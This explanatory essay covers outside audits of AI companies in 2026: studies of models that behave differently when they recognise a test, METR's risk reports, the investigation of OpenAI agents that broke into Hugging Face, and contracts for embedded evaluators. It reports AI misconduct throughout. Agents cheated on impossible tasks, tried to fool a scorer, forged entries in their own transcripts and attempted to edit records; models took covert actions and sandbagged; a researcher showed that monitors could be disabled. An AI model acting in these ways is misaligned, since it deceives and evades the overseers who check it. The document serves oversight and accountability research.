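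Counting how often a model mentions being tested can give a misleading picture of how often it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute of two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When the institute asked afterwards whether an interaction had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who only read the transcripts could easily have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests. The question itself may have prompted some of the recognition, though, so the answers do not show what the model had registered before it was asked.

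To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, researchers have to change that awareness. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did this with OpenAI by editing the chain of thought of the company's o3 model. Apollo's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that o3's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed reasoning about being tested. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The two experiments started from different rates, so they are best read separately, but both suggest that o3 took covert actions less often when it reasoned that it was being tested.

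Apollo Research uses these figures to argue that evaluators like itself need more access. The experiment required more than a standard API offers, because someone had to edit the reasoning before the model continued. A developer could let auditors make such edits on its own servers without giving them a copy of the weights.

Other evidence is mixed. In one study that Donnelly and colleagues cite, adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a distinction between tests and real use somewhere in the layers of all six open models it examined. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a frontier model because the model's output referred so often to being tested.

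Anthropic looked for unverbalised awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, using a method that turns activations into short English descriptions. It applied the method just before each of the model's replies in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. In its safety report on the model, Anthropic found signs of awareness in 7.6% of replies, unclear signs in 9.4% and none in 83.0%. Apollo Research reported rates of 6.5% for unverbalised awareness and 0.8% for verbalised awareness, so reading only what the model wrote would have missed most cases.

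As a check, Anthropic ran the same analysis on about 2,700 replies from its own staff's coding sessions with the model. Only seven showed internal signs of test awareness. This makes it less likely that the method flags test awareness indiscriminately, although coding sessions differ from dramatic test scenarios in many other ways. A second method, based on how activations differ between prompts that mention a test and prompts that don't, gave results that agreed only weakly with those of the first. The descriptions may also reflect artificial wording, as critics of the method have argued.

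Anthropic then took an early version of the model and suppressed the internal patterns associated with tests. The model cooperated somewhat more with people trying to misuse it, but the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Awareness of tests seems to have made this model look a little safer than it was, but does not seem to have hidden any major problems.

Later models do not show a simple trend. In June 2026, Anthropic reported significant rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 and said this awareness was "not always verbalized". It also reported that month that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

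It is also unclear whether auditors with full access could reliably detect unverbalised test awareness. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The symbol showed them which conversations the model had recognised as tests. They then tried ten probes, 22 versions of a method that translates activations into likely words, and a model trained to answer questions about activations. None could reliably predict when the symbol would appear.

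The answer key had limits. The symbol appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, an exam-style test, but on only 5.0% of requests from HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. The model seems to have recognised exam questions much more readily than safety tests. The model also relied on obvious cues in the prompts, which is one reason Donnelly and colleagues consider this an easy case. If current tools fail on an easy case, an auditor should not treat a clean result from them as proof that a model was unaware of the test.

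### Whether black-box access is enough

Much of Casper and colleagues' 2024 case against black-box audits rests on what auditors could do with a model's weights. Auditors could calculate gradients, which show how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use them to search for inputs that cause failures. They could also fine-tune the model to see whether this brings back harmful abilities that safety training had suppressed.

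They also think internal access could provide better evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect examples in which it doesn't. Showing that the model's activations contain no information about a user's politics would be stronger evidence, because the model would have no such information to use. But a probe may fail to find information that is there.

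*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is more favourable to black-box audits. It notes that they work for any type of model, and maintains that their results are guaranteed to match how a system would behave in practice. That guarantee may hold for a simple classifier, which gives the same output whether or not an auditor is watching, but the o3 experiment is a reason to doubt it for language models.

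Sarah Cen co-wrote both that paper and the 2026 comparison. The comparison's finding of diminishing returns gives limited support to her earlier position over Casper's, because the probes in the study only read activations. They could not calculate gradients or train the model, and Goyal and colleagues leave access to weights and training data for future work. Their results suggest that seeing a second or third hidden layer may add little for lie detection, but the study did not test what an auditor would gain from fine-tuning, which was the most effective method in the sandbagging game.

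Casper's case for white-box access is strongest for tasks that involve changing a model or searching for rare failures, and weakest for questions such as the fairness gap, which auditors can answer from outputs alone. For lie detection, a developer might provide most of the benefit by sharing activations from one layer, which reveals far less than sharing the weights. Auditors would do well to name the fault they are looking for when they request access, since the same access could be excessive for one audit and inadequate for another.

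None of these experiments compared auditors who had a developer's internal evaluation results with auditors who did not. Casper and colleagues argue that seeing those results would help auditors choose tests the developer had not already run. This is plausible, and the hidden-objective game suggests that training data can be valuable, but nobody has measured how much internal evaluation results would add.

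### From test models to frontier models

The small classifiers are useful mainly for showing why a type of access helps. A yes-or-no output cannot expose a substituted input, for the same reason in a model of any size. The particular gains, such as 0.05 for the layer closest to the input, may not carry over to frontier models, which have far more inputs and layers than the classifiers' five inputs and three hidden layers.

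Researchers can score an auditor by planting flaws in a model, but planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than real ones. Training a model on a single behaviour can leave clear traces in its activations, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a fault that emerged gradually over normal training might be more diffuse. But the sandbagging models came from a team trying to defeat the auditors, and Taylor and colleagues think accidental sandbagging might be easier to catch, especially if a model reasons about it in writing.

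The experiments on open models also rely heavily on Llama 3.3 70B. It was the basis for the main AuditBench models, the rebuilt hidden-objective model and both sandbagging models, and it was one of the four models in the lie-detection study. Some of the agreement between these experiments could therefore reflect the peculiarities of this one model, which is well behind the frontier.

Outside researchers cannot easily fill this gap. Goyal and colleagues needed every level of access, along with the right answers, to measure what each level adds. For a closed frontier model, usually only the developer has both the access and the records, which is why the figures for unverbalised awareness in Mythos Preview come from Anthropic's own tests.

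## What auditors saw of companies' internal evaluation data in 2026

Two projects in 2026 gave outside auditors access to developers' internal evaluation data. The experiments did not test the value of this data. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, led both projects. The first assessed the risks from AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer) inside four companies. In the second, staff from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

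Neither project had a comparison team working without the data, so the projects are more useful as a record of what companies shared, what they withheld, and how far outsiders could rely on what they received.

### The Frontier Risk Report

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test the most capable model it had internally and read that model's raw chains of thought. Each also supplied unpublished information about what its model could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly AI was progressing.

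According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies privately described incidents in which agents had misbehaved, their monitoring systems, and cases where a model's written reasoning had been misleading. METR concluded from what they disclosed about architecture that none of the four companies' best models could carry out a long series of reasoning steps without writing them down. The companies also said they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. METR could test how well models performed without written reasoning, but it seems to have had only the companies' word about training.

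Anthropic went further and let a METR researcher work inside the company for some weeks, with access to internal systems. The arrangement resembled the embedded assessments agreed in November 2026 but began as a separate project. The researcher posed as a misbehaving AI and tried to evade the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. Disabling or fooling the monitors took only modest effort. But monitors with access to the researcher's notes would have detected the attempt almost immediately, so METR thought a current model would find it very hard to do the same.

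METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its unpublished information could appear in public, and METR then wrote a single public report. The companies had no right to approve that report, but they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

Companies could still redact or anonymise any unpublished information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw without METR telling anyone, as long as it hadn't yet approved its information for release, so readers can't know whether another company started the process and dropped out.

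METR acknowledged that AI companies also influenced it less formally. Because it depends on good relations with them, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. One reader of METR's announcement concluded that METR needed the companies more than they needed its evaluations.

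METR's main finding was that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR took these from public documents, its own tests and the companies' private accounts, and outsiders could not have found the incidents that companies disclosed privately. METR told its supporters that its deep access let it set a limit on the risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects".

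Two later reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report show how much one auditor's access can vary between projects at the same company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. About two weeks later, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic also shared extensive unpublished data. METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two reviews covered different subjects, so comparing them does not show how much the extra data contributed.

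### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, after finding an unintended way to exchange messages. OpenAI invited three outsiders to study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

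Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the terms in unusual detail. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and had OpenAI intended them for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
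5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The investigators were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's own investigation and plans to prevent a repeat. They also could not look into how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a broader pattern.

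OpenAI limited the investigation to events from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. It said a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The investigators' evidence supported the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope. The window excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training from May onwards, and further break-ins into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

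The investigators accepted no payment. OpenAI gave them API credits, of which they used about $400,000, and raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute. They received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought, and a copy of the agents' main message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

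OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, although it agreed in advance that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms. It let them quote at most thirty excerpts of raw reasoning, while their private report to the company contained over a hundred. They paraphrased some of the others and marked where they were unsure what the agent had meant. Readers cannot compare these paraphrases with the originals. OpenAI also removed some details about the main model's training and the size of the experiments. The investigators say it redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise in the report.

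Shortly before the investigation began, METR had published its view of what outside investigators need after a serious incident. The Decoder's summary of that proposal makes it possible to compare the two:

| What METR wanted investigators to have | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to recreate the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a little activity |
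| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Nothing, since the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

An unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

The investigators could read what the agents had done but could not run the main model again under different conditions, so they could not experiment as programmers had with Word. For example, they thought the test had contributed to the misbehaviour, because its developers estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The transcripts support this explanation, but a better experiment would have been to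 give the same model only solvable tasks and see whether it still misbehaved.

### What the company's records added

Hugging Face could examine its own systems, and it counted about 17,600 actions by the intruders in its forensic analysis. Wijk and colleagues learned from the transcripts and messages that the agents had already found a way to produce an answer to any task in their test. But the agents wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face hoped to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts had assumed that the agents wanted to steal the test answers.

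Records at Hugging Face could hardly have revealed this, because they showed the agents' actions but not their reasoning. The case is good evidence that internal evaluation data can correct a plausible but mistaken explanation of why a model misbehaved, if the agents' written reasoning reflects their actual motives.

OpenAI published its own account on the same day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the 37-page account covered the whole incident but left out the exact prompt OpenAI's researchers had given the agents. It also included none of the agents' real messages, although OpenAI staff had shown some at a security conference earlier that month. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment had informed its analysis. The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's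 report before publication, and their task did not include confirming its claims.

### How OpenAI chose the data

Unlike the programmers who studied .doc, the investigators depended on the company to choose their material, and its first selections gave them a poor view of the incident.

On the first visit, OpenAI initially supplied about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts, then the full set of 1.2 million entries late on the last day. Most entries were fragments of files, so there were far fewer messages than entries. The investigators' first draft warned that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how OpenAI had put the data together or what was missing.

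They learned on the second visit that staff had found the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This was a sensible way to find agents that had taken part in the attack, but it could easily miss others that had helped without leaving those signs.

The investigators then found a way to estimate how much was missing from the transcripts. Agents had written every message on the board, so a complete set of transcripts should show which agent wrote each one. In a random sample of 100 messages, 15 related to the attack, and the investigators could identify which agent wrote only three of them. OpenAI later identified the agent for six of the 15 with a more detailed search. From a larger sample, it estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

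For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had interacted with the main board and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators sampled another 100 messages, traced 93 to the exact actions that produced them, and found a likely author for nearly all the rest. They concluded that they now had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, and that those transcripts recorded a little over 90% of the activity.

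The fuller data changed the report considerably. After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. With the new transcripts, they could see who had written and read particular messages, and follow large joint projects over several days. They also learned that "PHASEONE" was part of an agent's name, not a phase of one of these projects as they had thought. They found out only on this visit that agents had falsified some of the transcripts.

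The investigators compared two records of the same events, which made them somewhat less dependent on OpenAI's choices. But OpenAI had supplied both records, so the comparison would not have revealed any agents it had left out of both. The investigators saw no sign of such an omission, and OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted.

### Too much for people to read

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) estimated that together they contained as much text as 10,000 novels. The three investigators would have needed about nine years to read that much, even if each read a novel's worth every day.

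The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts instead. It searched the full set twelve times, each time for a particular kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to alert them. It picked out relevant passages, rated their importance and wrote up what it found. Its analysis ran to well over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not have time to read much of the final output from three of the searches.

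GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that the investigators sometimes did not notice for a while. It missed a large amount of data when preparing one chart, and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-looking description. GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then had a second AI review the case, and its review raised the possibility that the first had exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

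Using GPT-5.6 Sol also created a conflict of interest, since it was the other model involved in the attack and accounted for about 5% of the agents. The investigators did not catch it lying, but could not rule out that it had misled them. Using another company's model might have avoided the conflict, though OpenAI would presumably have been reluctant to send its transcripts to a competitor. OpenAI could perhaps have run an open-weight model on its own computers instead.

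Albergotti reported that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". Wijk and colleagues still thought it would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time they had, but they believed a person with enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors.

Programmers could use Word to test a parser quickly, but the investigators had no similar way to check GPT-5.6 Sol's account of a transcript. Someone had to go back to the transcript and read passages that were often unintelligible without a lot of context. An auditor who asks for internal evaluation data on this scale therefore also needs time, computing power and some way to test the AI that reads it.

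### Records that the agents had altered

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those examined, contained false entries that the agents had created. In one, an agent appears to tell the computer to print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST" because the agent had arranged for a different command to run. In its chain of thought, the agent then noted with excitement that the trick had worked.

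The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and the investigators found very little sign that the agents wanted to deceive people. But the investigators were reading transcripts that the agents had learned to falsify. All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They may have missed more skilful ones, which would have been harder to spot. The investigators thought extensive falsification unlikely, partly because they would then have expected to see some cases of medium severity.

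An early search for deception missed all the false entries, and a later one designed to find tampering still missed some. The raw reasoning in the transcripts was valuable because the investigators found no evidence that agents had tried to falsify it. An auditor who received only a list of commands and outputs would have been less likely to notice a false entry.

The copy of the message board raised a similar problem. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July. By the previous day, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board, so they could probably have changed or deleted messages. The investigators saw several failed attempts to do this and no successful ones, but their transcripts ended on 13 July. OpenAI had chosen that end date, which also limited the investigators' ability to check whether the evidence was intact.

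Investigators have to ask whether the model they are investigating could have changed the record of a past incident, because they cannot replace that record the way a programmer who distrusted a .doc file could make a new one.

### Whether it set a good precedent

Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an "excellent precedent". OpenAI brought them in while its own investigation was still under way, and its staff made time for them during an unusually busy period. The company shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and supplied more data when they found the earlier sets inadequate.

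They also acknowledged an interest in keeping companies willing to cooperate. They worried that if this investigation went badly for OpenAI, a company might not invite outsiders in after its next serious incident. This worry affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, though they stood by their substantive conclusions.

Critics thought three people were far too few for an incident of this size and the seven questions were too narrow. Some said a report was not independent if OpenAI could redact it, particularly when the investigators relied on the company's goodwill for access to future incidents. In the AI Now Institute's *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, chief scientist Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work at OpenAI, denied that trade secrets justified such limits. She pointed out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems,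 whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

The critics are probably right that the investigation's scope was too narrow. The outside team was not allowed to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to prevent another incident, which matter a great deal to the public. The findings still have value, because the investigators published embarrassing facts about the agents' behaviour and explained how they had at first drawn the wrong conclusions from the data.

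The exercise also depended heavily on OpenAI's willingness to extend it. The original plan was a single two-day visit. If OpenAI had held the investigators to that, they would have published without knowing that agents had falsified some of the records.

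## The contracts and laws that govern auditors' access

OpenAI's outside investigators saw as much as they did in August 2026 because the company kept agreeing to show them more. The next month, the heads of several AI companies promised auditors more regular access through embedded assessments, in which outside staff work inside a company's premises and systems for a set period. Anthropic and OpenAI have since made agreements for such assessments. These agreements largely determine what an auditor can see at either company and what the public hears about it, because the laws on AI give auditors few rights.

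### What testers could do before the pledges

OpenAI's earlier contracts, which it excerpts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), allowed testers to publish their research only if it was non-commercial, revealed nothing confidential and had OpenAI's written approval. Everything an unreleased model produced was confidential, as were the terms of the contract. A tester who found a fault in such a model therefore needed permission to report it and to tell readers that permission had been required.

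OpenAI said it reviewed publications to protect confidential information and check facts. It had let METR publish a report on GPT-5 and Apollo Research publish one on o1. It also offered to pay its testers, though some declined, and no payment depended on the results.

Some of these testers received a good deal of access to the models, including early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards and raw chains of thought. Others reviewed OpenAI's own tests. Before releasing its gpt-oss open-weight models, OpenAI fine-tuned them to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this work, so OpenAI showed reviewers its transcripts and methods over several weeks. It changed the process in response to their advice.

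Auditors often had little time. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra among the models the organisation has tested. Apollo had three days with it and could see the chain of thought on two of them. The model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples. Given this awareness and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

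Apollo had the model and its written reasoning but still could not say whether the model was safe, a result that fits the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). More time, the training records, or a chance to change what the model believed about being tested might have helped.

### The September pledges

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that leading AI companies let in outside auditors. He won rare support from his two main rivals, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, according to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. On 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems.

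Both companies also made promises about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) quotes Amodei saying evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

These phrases were ambiguous. Employees of an AI company have different levels of access, so "employee-like" access could mean that of a senior safety researcher or a salesperson. Editorial independence could mean that auditors may publish whatever they like, or only that they choose how to word what is left after the company removes its secrets.

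On 18 September more than a hundred people signed an open letter that tried to be more exact, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and staff of METR and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, all in a personal capacity. They set five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent of the company, keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
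2. Companies embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and can speak freely to the company's board.
4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding they can count on if a company objects to their work.
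5. Evaluators have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff.

Under the fifth condition, evaluators should see what senior staff see when carrying out comparable risk assessments, except for sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

The signatories accepted that companies could redact some material, but only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. A company could claim that much of its material is intellectual property, so how much it can redact depends largely on who decides which interests are critical.

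### The dispute over publication

By October the companies and the evaluators were arguing about the terms of access. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because findings might reveal trade secrets. The companies also worried that embedded evaluators might take what they learned to a rival. Under one proposal, company employees would watch the evaluators work. Another would have prevented evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

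The worry about rivals is reasonable, because few organisations can do this work and they tend to examine several companies. METR, for example, had assessed four in early 2026. But a rule against working at two companies at once would make it harder for evaluators to notice that one company's monitoring was much weaker than another's. If a company's employees watched the evaluators, both the evaluators and any staff who wanted to tell them about a problem would have reason to feel uncomfortable.

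Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety information from the public. Malicious people could use some of it, and some, such as details of training or computing power, is commercially sensitive. The NTIA, a US federal agency that advises on telecommunications policy, described similar risks in *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024). It warned that access could jeopardise trade secrets and the controls that prevent misuse, and that sensitive data could expose the people it described. It added that companies could reduce the risks to themselves by providing access through an API.

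Another person with experience of the companies told Reuters that the companies' secrets can overlap with the evidence an auditor needs, which leads to arguments and redactions. The amount of computing power used for training is a likely example, because rivals would like to know it and it could help an auditor judge how quickly a company's models might improve.

Evaluators say that testing a finished model misses much of the danger. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often seen only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. The problems that led to the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so such a test could not have caught them. A company may also use a model internally for a long time before release, and the model could do harm in that period. Other risks depend on the company's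 practices, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model and how staff respond to a warning. An auditor cannot learn about these practices by questioning the model.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that working inside a company may not achieve much. Evaluators could lack the access or resources they need, or the company could give their findings little weight in its decisions. Apollo proposed that evaluators start from a developer's own safety claims and try to verify or disprove them. This helps auditors in negotiations because they can ask for the records relevant to a particular claim, and a company that refuses has to leave that claim unsupported.

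The evaluators' case is mainly about what they need to see, while the companies object more to what information might get out. A contract could therefore give auditors wide access but restrict what they publish, as Anthropic's first agreement roughly does.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR staff employee-like access. IT之家 reported that six of them had received company hardware and office space, and had about the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. This arrangement comes close to meeting the AI Evaluator Forum's fifth condition. Anthropic also encouraged its employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who worked on risk.

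Anthropic pays METR nothing. METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees, and relies on funding from individuals, charities and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Critics still saw possible conflicts of interest and called for stronger government regulation. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks. The comparison flatters Anthropic, because a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot end the arrangement at will.

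Сизов (2026) wrote in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, an article in Ukrainian, that Anthropic cannot veto a METR report. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two agreed on beforehand, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

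Within three weeks, METR published a report showing how much a company can remove without a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the confidential details it removed could help its competitors move faster.

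METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on the missing information. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what was redacted. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what it meant. Readers therefore cannot tell whether they would have drawn the same conclusions as METR.

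Anthropic also seems to have had broader redaction rights in this assessment than it had announced in October. METR says Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, whereas the announcement limited redactions to narrow categories. METR may have carried out the assessment under separate terms. If so, the terms could differ between reports, and readers would need to check them for each one.

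The report's findings still worried people in the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which noted that some of them called for new regulation to prevent AI systems from building ever more powerful successors. A trusted auditor's conclusions can apparently influence a debate even when the auditor cannot show most of the evidence.

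Anthropic also named as evaluators SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and Accenture, a large consulting firm with which it announced an embedded evaluation. It was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic wants its evaluators to be independent and says they should not hold equity in the company they examine. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would also rule out an evaluator that has significant other business with the company, which raises a question about a consulting firm with many corporate clients.

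### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They were Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company as saying that assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, and discussions with staff. Each assessor has a narrower task:

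| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI agreed to share |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour |
| Goodfire | Problems that arise during training | The internals of models |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Checkpoints to query, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records |
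| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected internal tests, transcripts, safety documents |

All four agreements cover more than testing a finished model, and three expressly include internal evaluation data. The METR agreement gives the assessor the most freedom, since METR can set its own priorities and repeat its searches and experiments, though only on that one training run. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second test of OpenAI's monitoring.

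Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for conflicts of interest and problems with security or confidentiality. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI provides computing power, devices and workspace.

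The Goodfire agreement looks more like consulting than auditing. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make models safer, though Goodfire also intends to publish some. Mowshowitz thought the agreement resembled contract work, and passed on a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The work may well be useful, but it should reassure the public less than an assessment written for outsiders would.

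### Whether the assessors receive weights or activations

None of the four descriptions includes a promise to give an assessor its own copy of a model's weights. Apollo and METR do have access to checkpoints, which are saved weights. METR's agreement mentions "sampling" checkpoints, which means running them and collecting their answers. An auditor can do this on OpenAI's computers without being able to read or copy the weights.

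Goodfire is the most likely of the four to work with activations. OpenAI says Goodfire's researchers will "analyze model internals", and Goodfire's published research on neurons depends on measuring activations and switching them off. If Goodfire does the same at OpenAI, its staff will have close to white-box access, probably on a platform inside OpenAI's systems. The assessor with the deepest access to the models would then be the one that reports mainly to the developer.

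Apollo had argued in May that evaluators needed white-box access to deal with models that recognise tests. Its agreement with OpenAI provides training data and records of interventions during training, which could help show whether training rewarded deceptive behaviour. How well Apollo can answer its question about detecting covert plans will depend a good deal on whether it can also inspect activations or edit a model's reasoning, as it did in its earlier work with o3.

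### Redactions and employees' statements

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them, a right it calls "meta-transparency" and considers essential to the pilot. Apollo plans two reports, one on what training rewarded and another on tests, internal use and the detection of subversion.

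Transluce has editorial control over its report and can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also list what access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. This restriction seems hard to reconcile with the evaluators' argument that some of the worst risks arise before release.

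The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can take a dispute about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or approach the committee directly. This gives someone above the company's management a chance to act on findings the public cannot see, but the arrangement gives Transluce no one outside the OpenAI organisation to appeal to.

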